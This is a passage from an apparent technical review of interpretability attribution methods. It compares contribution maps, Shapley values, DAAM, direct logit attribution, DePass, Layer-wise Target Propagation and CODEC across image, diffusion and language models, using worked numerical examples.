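Neither the digit study nor the Mixtral study produces a contribution map over generated tokens or logits. Dixit and colleagues present MSA as closing a gap for pixels, tokens and logits, but they demonstrate it only for pixels. A map for Mixtral would need one value for each pair of expert and possible next token. With 256 experts and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is about 8.2 million values for each generated token.

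### Word-to-pixel maps in diffusion models

Many newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Research on these models has produced maps that look much like contribution maps, but most of them credit the words of the prompt, so they belong with the methods that credit inputs for every output element.

The best-known method is DAAM, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *What the DAAM*. It uses cross-attention, the part of the model that connects the prompt to the image. At each position in the image, cross-attention gives every word a weight between 0 and 1. DAAM enlarges each word's grid of weights to the size of the image and adds up the grids over all attention heads, layers and denoising steps to produce one heat map per word.

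Tang and colleagues considered methods closer to SHAP or ablation. Gradients would have required a separate calculation for every pixel at every step, which took too much computation. When they removed or changed parts of the input in pilot experiments, even small changes produced a significantly different image.

DAAM's maps have one value per pixel, as contribution maps do, but lack their mathematical properties. A word's weight is never negative, so a map cannot show that a word darkened a pixel or suppressed an object. The weights at each position also sum to 1 over all the tokens in the prompt, so the maps for all the tokens add up to the same value at every pixel. A full set of Shapley Modes instead adds up to the generated picture minus the null output.

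Tang and colleagues hand-outlined the objects in 100 images generated from realistic captions and compared the outlines with each noun's map. The best version of the maps had an average IoU of 60.7% across the nouns. Marking the whole image as the object scored 21.1%, and CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline objects from text, scored 71.6%. Fifty people also rated maps for various parts of speech, and the average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2 out of 5.

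These results show that the map for "dog" usually covers the dog, but a word can also affect pixels outside its object. When Tang and colleagues kept the layout of a scene fixed and changed only an adjective, the entire image changed. The attention maps for adjectives also spread far beyond the objects those adjectives described, so attention captures at least part of this effect. Comparing the maps with object outlines cannot measure how much of the effect attention misses.

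Later studies disagree about how literally to interpret attention scores. *Making Training-Free Diffusion Segmentors Scale with the Generative Power* (2026) interprets a word's higher attention score at a pixel as a larger contribution to that pixel. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) treats attention as roughly approximating the link between words and pixels and proposes a way to calibrate it. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses DAAM as its baseline but warns that attention maps do not reliably outline objects. The more cautious interpretation fits the evidence better, because none of these maps measures what happens to a pixel when a word is missing.

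The maps also depend on which parts of the model they include. Tang and colleagues found that the maps needed all the layers and denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Seg4Diff* (2025) examined newer models that process text and image together and found an especially close match between words and image regions in layer 9, where individual heads focused on different parts of an object. DAAM gives every head equal weight, while *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) selects heads by how often they respond to a particular concept. If this outlines objects more accurately, the maps would be more useful for finding them, but they could still leave out a word's effects elsewhere in the image.

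*The Cow of Rembrandt* (2025) uses DAAM to study art by comparing the maps for words that describe a picture's content with the maps for words that describe its style. Style words are difficult for any method that looks for a region belonging to each word, because a style can affect the whole picture. A map that covers the whole picture may be correct, but it shows little about what the style word changed.

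Other methods credit the training data. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches of a generated image with patches of the training images. It weights each training patch's contribution to a generated pixel, with larger weights for more similar patches, then combines the weights into a score for each training image. The patch weights keep spatial detail that most methods in this area discard. According to *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), most reduce the generated image to a single number before dividing the credit.

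Work on the internal parts of diffusion models comes closest to Dixit and colleagues' question. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) scores attention heads and MLPs with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a component's output. In one example, two images start from the same noise but differ in the colour of a door. A component gets a high score if replacing its output from the first image with its output from the second would shift the description of the door towards the second image's colour.

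The paper then tests the scores, which are gradient estimates, by swapping the high-scoring components and checking whether the generated image becomes more like the other one. But each component receives a score for only one attribute, so the method can identify the components responsible for the colour of the door without showing what else they change in the picture.

A full contribution map would show those other effects, but computing one for a diffusion model would raise the same problem that Tang and colleagues found when they made small changes to the input. If removing an attention head moved a dog from the left of the image to the right, the difference between the two images would contain a dog-shaped patch on each side. The map would then suggest that the head had drawn a dog on the left and erased one on the right, even if the head controlled only the dog's position.

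## How are contributions to tokens and logits measured in language models?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Unlike a pixel's brightness, a token can't change by a small amount. If removing an attention head changes the next token from "Paris" to "London", that change is not a quantity that can be divided among the model's parts. But before choosing a token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. An analyst can divide these logits, or the log-probabilities calculated from them, among the model's parts.

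The analyst also has to stop the text from changing. Suppose the intact model answers "Paris is the capital" and a damaged version answers "The capital is Paris". The third token is "the" in one answer and "is" in the other, so subtracting the scores at that position would compare two different points in two different sentences. The remedy is to feed the intact model's answer to every damaged version and record how strongly each version supports that answer, whatever it would have written itself. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, score a fixed answer this way:

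$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the answer's token at position t, and y_{<t} is the part of the answer before it. Every term uses the same earlier tokens in every run, so the positions always match. However, the contributions concern only this answer and don't show what the damaged model would have generated instead.

### Direct logit attribution

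Most language models are transformers, which keep a hidden state, a list of often several thousand numbers, at each token position. Every attention layer and MLP block adds its output to that list. The final state at the last position is therefore a sum:

$$h = h_0 + \sum_{\ell} a_\ell + \sum_{\ell} m_\ell$$

The hidden state h is the sum of h₀, the starting state of the last token, and the outputs a_ℓ and m_ℓ of the attention layer and MLP in each layer ℓ. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If r_y is the row for token y, the logit for y is the dot product r_y · h. Since h is a sum, so is the logit, and a component that adds the vector c to h contributes r_y · c to the logit. Repeating this for every row gives a contribution map for the component, with one value per vocabulary token. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution.

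*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives this sum while ignoring normalisation. With normalisation, the contributions still add up exactly if the analyst divides every component's output by the scale from the intact run. In the earlier example, removing a head raised the logit from 0.8 to 1, so the head's contribution under ablation is −0.2, which includes its effect on the scale. At the fixed scale, its contribution is 0.2.

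Direct attribution takes very little compute because a single run of the intact model produces every component's output. Mixtral, for example, adds each expert's weighted output to the hidden state, so one run would give a map of direct contributions to the vocabulary logits for every expert used in that run.

An attention head's contribution can be divided further into shares from each earlier position, because the head multiplies each position's value vector by an attention weight and adds up the results. Zeng and colleagues use these shares to study conflicting instructions, such as a system message that asks for English and a user message that asks for French. They compare how much each message contributes, through each head, to the logit of the first answer token. In the heads where the user's message contributes more, they weaken its value vectors and strengthen those of the system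 message. On one set of simple conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message 83.5% of the time with this edit, up from 6.8%. This shows that the edit works, but it is weaker evidence that attribution found the right heads, because the same edit might also help in heads chosen another way.

By the later layers, the hidden state at "French" contains information that earlier layers brought in from other words, so a position's share is also not quite the contribution of the word at that position.

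### Which differences affect the prediction?

A model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Adding the same number b to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e^b, so the probabilities stay the same. In a vocabulary of three tokens, a component that adds (3, 3, 3) has no effect on the prediction, even if its entries are larger than those of any other component. A component that adds (5, 4, 3) makes the third token less likely, even though it raises that token's logit, because it raises the other two by more.

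An analyst can remove the shared part by subtracting each map's average over the vocabulary, which is called centring. The two maps become (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Centring is linear, so an analyst can apply it after computing the maps, and the centred maps add up to the centred logits.

The other solution is to explain the difference between two logits, because any offset that the two tokens share cancels in the subtraction. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Sparse Readout Prism* from Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. The prompt describes a programmer who reproduced a crash, and it ends with "filed a". The logit for "bug" is then 20.37 higher than the logit for "insect". They divide this difference among features that they learned from the rows of the unembedding matrix, and the largest contributions come from features related to software defects. The contributions add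 up to 20.43, which leaves an error of −0.06.

Logit differences are better than centred values for explaining why a model chose one plausible answer over another. Suppose a component adds 4 to the logits of both "Paris" and "Lyon" and nothing to the rest of a large vocabulary. Its centred value is almost 4 for each city, but it adds nothing to the difference between them, so it doesn't make the model prefer one to the other. Centring subtracts the average over the whole vocabulary, which gives equal weight to thousands of tokens that had almost no chance of appearing.

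Some models also apply a nonlinear limit, called a softcap, to the logits. Direct contributions in such a model add up to the scores before the softcap, not to the final logits. Because of the softcap, He and colleagues left two Gemma-4 models out of one comparison.

Probabilities are harder to divide than logits because a component can make an answer more likely without changing its logit. Suppose there are only two tokens, the answer and a rival, and both logits start at 0. Component A adds 2 to the answer, and component B subtracts 2 from the rival. Either component alone raises the answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and together they raise it to 0.98. Averaging over the two orders gives these Shapley values:

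| Target | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's logit | 2 | 0 |
| The answer's logit minus the rival's | 2 | 2 |
| The answer's probability | 0.24 | 0.24 |

An analyst who looked only at the answer's logit would conclude that B did nothing. A contribution to probability also depends on the model's existing probabilities. Raising the answer's logit lead from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to its probability, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. Since the probabilities over the vocabulary sum to 1, each component's contributions to them must sum to zero.

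The log-probability is often a good compromise. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it, and it rises when the logits of competing tokens fall, although it too changes little once the model is nearly certain of an answer. But it is not a linear function of the hidden state, so projecting each component's output onto the vocabulary can't split it into contributions from each component. An analyst can instead ablate components and measure how the log-probability changes.

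### The direct path is only part of the effect

Direct attribution measures what a component itself adds to the final state, but leaves out what later layers do with its output. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the answer's logit, and a later component uses its output to add 4 more, but would add nothing without it. Direct attribution gives the early component a contribution of 1, although removing it would lower the logit by 5.

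| Measure | Early component | Later component |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 1 | 4 |
| Removing one component at a time | 5 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 |

Direct attribution adds up to the full logit of 5 but assigns little of it to the component that started the process. Ablating one component at a time counts the 4 twice. Shapley values include the indirect effect and still add up to 5, but computing them requires running the model on every combination of components.

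The omission is even more serious for the words of a prompt. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* that a token's starting state has no direct effect on the logits at any later position. In "The capital of France is", direct attribution gives the starting state of "France" zero contribution to "Paris", because all of its influence passes through attention.

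In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured how much direct attribution and intervention can disagree in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model outputs a single score instead of a logit for each token in a vocabulary, but its final state is still a sum of the components' outputs, so each component still has a direct contribution. Nadaf calculated this contribution for 64 components, the attention and MLP blocks in each of 32 layers. He then used activation patching, replacing a component's activity with its activity on a worse answer to the same prompt, and measured the change in the score. The table shows the rank correlation between the sizes of the direct contributions and those of the patching effects.

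| Type of answer pair | Skywork reward model | ArmoRM reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions in Skywork, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The first MLP had the largest patching effect, at 30.31, followed by the second MLP and the first attention layer. The late MLPs had patching effects close to zero.

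Nadaf explains that other paths can make up for a missing late MLP, whereas the rest of the network depends on the early layers. This cannot be the whole explanation for the last MLP, because no later layer can compensate for it. Only the final normalisation comes between its output and the score, so patching it should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. If the MLP added about 5.6 to both answers, that would explain the near-zero effect, and the 5.6 would resemble an offset shared by every logit. If the 5.6 is the difference between those contributions, the disagreement must have another cause, such as the treatment of the normalisation.

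The effect of the first MLP is almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between Skywork's scores for better and worse answers on helpfulness. The two answers contain different words, so patching a whole layer gives many positions activations that the model computed for another word. This may disrupt how the model processes the text as well as transfer the difference in quality.

Nadaf acknowledges that each correlation comes from a single pair of answers. Six pairs are enough to show that a large direct contribution doesn't guarantee a large causal effect, but not enough to say how much the two usually disagree. ArmoRM's direct contributions are also approximate, because the model combines 19 objectives in proportions that depend on the prompt, while the analysis uses their plain average.

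### DePass

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, include indirect effects without removing anything. Their method follows each input token's contribution through the network:

1. Run the model normally and record its attention weights, neuron activations and normalisation scales.
2. Split the hidden state at every position into one part per input token. At the start, a position's whole state belongs to its own token, and the other parts are zero.
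3. Pass each part through the attention layers with the recorded weights. Attention then only multiplies and adds, so the parts still sum to the original state.
4. Divide the recorded output of each MLP neuron among the parts.
5. After the last layer, multiply each part by the unembedding matrix to get its contribution to every logit.

Dividing a neuron's output is the difficult step, because a neuron responds to the whole state and its response is nonlinear. Hong and colleagues give part m the share

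$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{f\cdot x_m}}{\sum_{j} e^{f\cdot x_j}}$$

where x_m is the part and f is the vector of weights through which the neuron reads the hidden state. The shares sum to 1, so the contributions add up to the logit. But a part that is zero still gets a share, because e⁰ is 1. If one part has a score of 1 and another is absent, the absent part receives 27% of the neuron's output. If one part has a score of 2 and 99 others are absent, the only active part receives just 7%. This conflicts with the dummy-player property and suggests that long prompts could spread the credit very thinly.

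Hong and colleagues describe the rule as heuristic and justify it by its results. On a set of factual sentences, they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-2-7B. It fell by 80.8% with their rule, compared with 64.8% and 59.4% with two rules that divide the output in proportion to the scores. This suggests that their rule ranks tokens better than those two, but a good ranking doesn't show that the sizes are right.

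Freezing the attention weights also means that DePass misses some contributions. A word may matter mainly because it directs attention to another word, but DePass credits only the word whose content moved.

The method can return contributions to every token in the vocabulary, so one can compare two continuations. Hong and colleagues give the scores for "The capital of France is" when the next token is "Paris" and when it is "known". Subtracting one set of scores from the other removes any offset the two logits share.

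| Input token | Contribution to "Paris" | Contribution to "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Total | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

"Capital" seems by far the most important word for "Paris", but much of its contribution also supports "known". "France" contributes slightly more than "capital" to the model's preference for "Paris" over "known".

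DePass can also trace an internal signal back to the input tokens that caused it. Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise hidden states associated with false statements, then gave models questions accompanied by false information. Llama-2-7B answered 57.5% of one set correctly without the false information and 10.2% with it. Removing the tokens whose own hidden states the classifier marked as untruthful raised accuracy to 25.7%. Removing the same number of tokens, but using DePass to find the sources of the untruthful signal, raised it to 43.1%. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The two exceptions were Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

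### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), a method from Jantsch and colleagues, works in the opposite direction. It starts with the unembedding row of one target token and carries it backwards through the network. At each layer it computes a new vector, the effective target, which represents how a change in the hidden state at that point would affect the target's logit. The dot product of this vector with a component's output is the component's contribution, including its effects through later layers. In the example of the early and later components, the early one's contribution would be its full effect of 5.

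LTP has to simplify each layer to pass the target back through it. In the models that Jantsch and colleagues focus on, an MLP neuron multiplies a gate, which controls how much passes through, by a content value. If the gate is 2 and the content is 3, the output is 6, and all of it could be credited to either factor. LTP gives each factor half of the credit, or 3. This matches their Shapley values when removing a factor means setting it to zero, because the output is zero if either factor is zero. In attention, LTP gives half of the credit to the content that a head moves and half to the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. Unlike DePass, LTP can therefore credit a word for directing attention.

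Jantsch and colleagues used equal weights throughout as a compromise. When they varied the weights, scores for input tokens were most accurate with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, and scores for heads and neurons with about 20%.

The first test of the token scores erases the highest-scoring tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, then measures the probability of the correct next token. The second test keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and measures the same probability. The table shows the average from the second test minus the average from the first, as a percentage of the intact model's probability, so higher values indicate better token scores.

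| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | Factual sentences | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

LTP, developed by the team that ran this comparison, has the highest score on all three, though plain average attention comes close on the questions. DePass scores below a random ranking on the film reviews. The evidence for a positive or negative opinion is often spread across a review, and DePass may have further difficulty because it gives credit to absent parts. Hong and colleagues, who developed DePass, had found it better than attention scores at identifying the most important tokens, but they used other models and removed tokens from the prompt instead of erasing them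 in place.

LTP's results for internal components are mixed. On the factual sentences, LTP scored 123.50, compared with 92.77 for ranking attention heads by the size of their activity. A score above 100 is possible because keeping only the most helpful components leaves out those that work against the answer. On sentences in which the model must supply the right name, LTP scored 86.87, below the simple ranking's 92.92. Jantsch and colleagues attribute part of this gap to using logits as the target, because LTP then doesn't count suppressing a rival answer as a contribution.

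They also compared LTP with activation patching on 200 of the name sentences. Across all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary correlation between the two methods was 0.80, and they shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39 because about 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that had a real effect, it was 0.905. This agreement is much closer than Nadaf found for direct attribution, as expected given that LTP includes indirect effects, but the comparison is rough because Nadaf studied whole layers of reward models on different texts.

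LTP's contributions do not add up to the logit. Jantsch and colleagues report a loss of about 2.3% per layer, which they describe as small. But over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the losses would add up to about 73%, and they report an average gap of 0.73 at the input. If that gap is a share of the logit, the token scores account for only about a quarter of the logit. DePass accounts for the whole logit but ranked tokens less accurately than LTP in this test.

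DePass and LTP also suit different questions. DePass carries each player's part forward to all the logits, so it computes that player's contributions to every logit together, whereas LTP computes every player's contribution to one logit at a time. For one target token per text, LTP took 129 seconds on the passage questions, while DePass took 5,452 and activation patching 5,371. But for a full map over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, LTP would need 32,000 backward passes at every output position and would lose its speed advantage.

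Designers can avoid some of these approximations by building the division into the model's architecture. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) placed a layer of named concepts between the transformer and the unembedding matrix of Steerling-8B, so that the logits are an exact sum of concept contributions. They also trained the model on text with masked tokens, so a mask is a familiar replacement for a missing word. They report that the model scores within about 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The exact sum covers only the last step, from concepts to logits, and does not explain how the transformer computed the concepts.

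### One value for each pair of tokens

For a longer answer, each answer token is a separate target. With the text fixed, the contributions form a matrix with a row for each prompt token and a column for each answer token. Admoni and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the answer tokens before calculating contributions, so each prompt token gets a single score. This can hide which answer token a prompt token contributed to. Suppose the prompt politely asks for the capital of France and the answer is "Certainly, Paris". The single scores don't show whether the polite wording contributed to "Certainly" or to "Paris".

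| Prompt word | Contribution to "Certainly" | Contribution to "Paris" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| please | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| capital | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| France | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The sums make "please" seem the most important word and "capital" seem irrelevant, but the matrix shows that "please" affected only the tone and that "capital" helped produce "Paris".

Admoni and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation of its answer relies on the same prompt words as the answer itself. They estimated each word's contribution with LIME, which hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. For each multiple-choice answer, they sampled five explanations of up to 400 tokens and compared the ranking of prompt words for the answer with the ranking for each explanation. On common-sense questions, the average rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations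 and 0.32 for the best.

A low correlation might mean that the explanation misrepresents the decision. It might also mean that most of the explanation's tokens restate the question, link clauses or describe the wrong options, and outweigh the few that give the reason. With a matrix, an analyst could compare the answer with those few tokens alone. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an explanation of 400, the matrix would hold only 40,000 values. LIME would need no extra runs of the model, because scoring a fixed text already produces a log-probability for every token in it.

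A complete matrix also needs rows for the earlier answer tokens, since each one becomes an input for predicting the next. If an answer contains "Catalonia" as two tokens, "Catal" and "onia", the second is almost certain once the first has appeared. Removing a word from the prompt will barely change the log-probability of "onia", so most of the credit for it belongs to "Catal".

DePass can produce such a matrix from a fixed text because it keeps a separate part for every input token at every position. The result depends on what counts as one player. For a prompt beginning "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", Hong and colleagues scored the two pieces of "Catalonia" at 6.16 and 1.27, which sum to 7.43. When they treated the name as a single player from the start, its score was 6.38, and the difference went to the other words in the prompt.

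## When is a full map better than a single score?

A contribution map divides up the output itself, such as a face or a forecast. Researchers often instead want to divide up a measure of how good the output is, such as a classifier's accuracy. Fakhar and colleagues describe the first as taking apart the outcome and the second as taking apart a description of it. They think the choice between them depends on the question.

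### From a map to a score

An analyst can use finished maps to calculate scores for any weighted sum of the outputs. In the three-pixel network, the units have activities a = 2 and b = 1, and the pixels have brightness a, a + b and max(a, b). With zero ablation, the maps are (2, 2, 1.5) for a and (0, 1, 0.5) for b. To explain the total brightness of the last two pixels, the analyst adds the last two entries of each map, which gives 3.5 for a and 1.5 for b. These are the exact Shapley values for the total because it is a weighted sum of the outputs. The analyst can choose the region after computing the maps.

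Quality measures are usually nonlinear. A simple one is the negative squared error between a coalition's output and the intact output, (2, 3, 2), so a perfect match scores 0.

| Units left in place | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | −17 |
| a only | (2, 2, 2) | −1 |
| b only | (0, 1, 1) | −9 |
| a and b | (2, 3, 2) | 0 |

Restoring a adds 16 to the score if a is restored first and 9 if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is the average, 12.5. Restoring b adds 8 or 1, so its Shapley value is 4.5. The two values add up to 17, the full improvement in the score.

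The maps alone are not enough to compute these numbers. Suppose that in a second network, a always adds (2, 2, 1.5) and b always adds (0, 1, 0.5), whichever is restored first. It has the same maps and the same full output as the original. But a alone now scores −1.25 and b alone scores −10.25, so the Shapley values for the score are 13 and 4. The difference comes from the third pixel, where the units overlap in the original network but not in the second.

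When units never interact, an analyst can use a shortcut for squared error, multiplying each entry of a map by the full output minus the null output at that pixel and adding up the results. For unit a, this gives 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 13. In a real network the shortcut gives only an approximation, and the maps don't show how close it is.

The score also depends on the goal. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes 26 explanation methods in a common framework, distinguishes methods that compare the output with the correct answer from methods that compare it with the intact model's own output. For example, if the third pixel should have a brightness of 1 but the intact network gives it 2, unit a gets a credit of 2.5 for that pixel when measured against the intact output, but −0.5 when measured against the correct answer, because a causes the error.

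A generated face has no correct version, so the obvious target is the face that the intact model generates. With that target, a filter that adds a blemish would get positive credit for helping to reproduce the blemish. To learn which filters make faces look realistic, an analyst would need a separate measure of realism.

### What a total hides

Even an exact total can summarize a map poorly. The table shows four invented maps of four pixels each, and three ways to reduce each map to a single number.

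| Map | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (−4, 0, 0, 0) | −4 | 4 | 16 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 0 | 8 | 16 |

The last unit changes every pixel, but its sum is zero because the bright and dark changes cancel. Summing absolute values prevents this, but gives the same total to a unit that brightens one pixel, a unit that darkens it and a unit that slightly brightens all four. Summing squares gives more weight to concentrated effects, so it separates the second map from the rest, but it still gives the first, third and fourth the same total. None of these totals shows where the changes are.

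Absolute and squared totals also lose completeness. If one unit has the map (3, −3) and another has (−3, 3), together they contribute nothing to the output, but each has an absolute total of 6. The absolute totals of all the units can therefore add up to far more than the output.

Sampling error also inflates the absolute total, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Suppose a filter has no effect on a face of 12,288 elements, and each entry of its estimated map has a typical error of 0.001. If the errors are normally distributed, its absolute total would be about 9.8 on average, which is more than the true total of 6.1 for a filter that brightened every element by 0.0005. An analyst who totals squares instead of absolute values can avoid this bias by computing one map from each half of the orderings, multiplying the two maps element by element and adding up the products.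 The errors in the two halves are independent, so their products average out to zero.

### One target for a thousand classes

Melander and colleagues' contribution decomposition (CODEC) finds groups of channels that act together. It normally measures contributions to one number per image, the highest logit, because an array covering every logit would be too large to decompose.

Computing the larger array would also take a long time, because each logit needs its own gradient calculations. For one target logit, computing the contributions at 16 layers of ResNet-50 for 50,000 photographs took about 4.1 hours on one graphics card. At that rate, computing them for 1,000 logits would take more than five months.

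CODEC measures contributions with Integrated Gradients, a method that gradually changes a baseline image into the photograph. The researchers used ten steps. At each one, they multiplied the change in a unit's activation by the slope of the logit with respect to that activation, then added up the results:

$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{k}\Big(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

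Here C_j is the contribution of unit j, y is the logit and h_j^{(k)} is the unit's activation at step k. With enough steps, the contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the photograph's logit minus the baseline's. Ten steps can leave an error. For example, if y = h² and h rises from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps, the sum is 1.10 instead of 1.

Integrated Gradients and MSA treat overlapping units differently. When a and b in the three-pixel network increase together from zero, a stays twice as large as b, so max(a, b) always equals a. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns all of the third pixel's brightness to a, while MSA assigns a quarter of it to b. The gradient result describes the intact network better, but it doesn't show that b could supply half of the brightness if a were missing.

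In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, each channel has a grid of activations, and CODEC computes a contribution for each position in the grid. The grid of contributions resembles a contribution map, but it has the shape of the hidden layer, and every entry is a contribution to the same logit. Melander and colleagues sum these contributions to get one number per channel.

Contributions can cancel in that sum too. If a channel contributes 5 at one position and −5 at another, its sum is zero. Separating the signs before adding keeps a positive part of 5 and a negative part of −5. The paper's main text describes separating the signs first, but a formula in its supplement adds first. The order matters because the researchers used only positive contributions to find groups of channels.

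The sparse autoencoder that finds these groups, or contribution modes, tries to reconstruct each image's list of channel contributions, c, from a small number of modes:

$$\hat{c} = Dz$$

Each column of D is a mode, with a weight of zero or more for every channel, and z holds the strength of each mode in the image. If two modes have weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and both have strength 1, the reconstructed contributions are (1, 2, 1). The standard set-up has three times as many modes as channels. The autoencoder squeezes each strength into the range from 0 to 1 and sets anything below 0.9 to zero, so a mode is either absent or has a strength of at least 0.9.

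On average across layers, the reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variation in contributions and 84% of the variation in activations, so contributions were no easier to compress. But the contribution modes matched image classes more closely, especially in the middle layers. This is partly due to the choice of target. For most photographs of pandas, the highest logit is the panda logit, so the contributions already depend on the class, while activations do not.

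The ablation tests are stronger evidence. For each of the 1,000 classes, Melander and colleagues found the mode that best matched it and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. They then compared the effect on that class with the effect on a random other class. These ablations required removing fewer channels than ablations based on activation modes, and they became much more effective between the 6th and 7th blocks of the network. Removing the channels in dog-related modes from layers 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs but left its performance on other classes largely intact.

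They also did the reverse and kept only the selected channels. The reduced network accurately classified black widow spiders and nothing else. In the dog experiment, accuracy on other classes fell almost to zero. These results are harder to interpret, because a network that labeled every photograph "black widow" would also be right about every black widow and wrong about everything else. Counting how often the reduced network gives that label to other photographs would show whether it does this.

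CODEC was less effective on ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. Removing a whole attention layer or MLP from one block lowered performance by only about 10%, because information can bypass the removed part. Activation modes matched the classes more closely than contribution modes at two of the three kinds of location tested, but removing them from the running hidden state in the deeper half of the model harmed other classes more than the intended one. Contribution modes did better there, so how closely a mode matched a class poorly predicted how much it mattered for recognising that class.

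A channel that raises the highest logit may raise the second-highest just as much, so Melander and colleagues also tried explaining the difference between the two. The autoencoder reconstructed contributions to this difference about as well, with an R² above 0.85 in the four layers they analysed. Using the difference is a good compromise for a classifier, but it would not work for a generated face, because pixels don't compete with each other as classes do.

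### How evenly is the credit spread?

Some questions concern the network as a whole, such as whether a few neurons do most of the work. Dixit and colleagues answer this for their digit classifier with an index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. They square the contributions first so that positive and negative values do not cancel. A standard index of this kind for n neurons is

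$$D = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\phi_i^2}{\sum_j \phi_j^2}$$

Here φ_i is the contribution of neuron i, and p_i is its share of the sum of squared contributions. The index is 0 if only one neuron contributes and 1 if all contribute equally. Four neurons with contributions of 3, 1, 0 and 0 have shares of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the index is 0.23. With absolute values instead of squares, the shares would be 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the index would be 0.41. Squaring therefore makes the same network look more concentrated, so indices are comparable only if they are computed from the contributions in the same way.

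Melander and colleagues use a related measure, the Hoyer index, which runs in the opposite direction, from 0 when all channels contribute equally to 1 when only one contributes. For the same four neurons, it is 0.74.

An even spread of credit can have two different causes. Four neurons might each supply a quarter of the performance, or any one of them might be enough without the other three. In both cases each neuron gets a quarter of the credit and the index is 1, but in the second network an engineer could remove any three neurons without loss. Dixit and colleagues found that regularisation concentrated the computation, but the index doesn't show whether it left fewer neurons doing the work or fewer duplicates.

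The index also depends on the choice of target. If ten neurons each determine the accuracy on a different digit, then for any single digit, one neuron has all the credit and the index is 0. For overall accuracy, with equally common digits, all ten neurons have equal credit and the index is 1. The ten values per neuron show that each neuron specializes in one digit, which a single score for overall accuracy would hide.

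### Grouping units by their maps

Another way to summarise thousands of maps is to group similar ones. Dixit and colleagues grouped face filters with the Louvain algorithm after k-means, t-SNE and DBSCAN had failed to produce useful groups. They set the strength of the link between two maps to the absolute value of their correlation, so a filter that brightens the mouth is strongly linked to one that darkens it, even though their correlation is negative. This suits a search for filters that affect the same part of the face, but the maps in a group can cancel out, so their average may be almost blank.

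Two units having similar maps does not show how they work together. The table compares three ways two units could produce a pixel with a brightness of 2, if the pixel is black without them.

| How the pixel gets its brightness | Shapley value of each unit | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The pixel needs both units | 1 | 2 | 2 |
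| Either unit is enough | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Units can have identical maps whether they work independently, depend on each other or duplicate each other, because the Shapley value divides any joint effect equally. A correlation between maps therefore doesn't show which of these relationships the units have.

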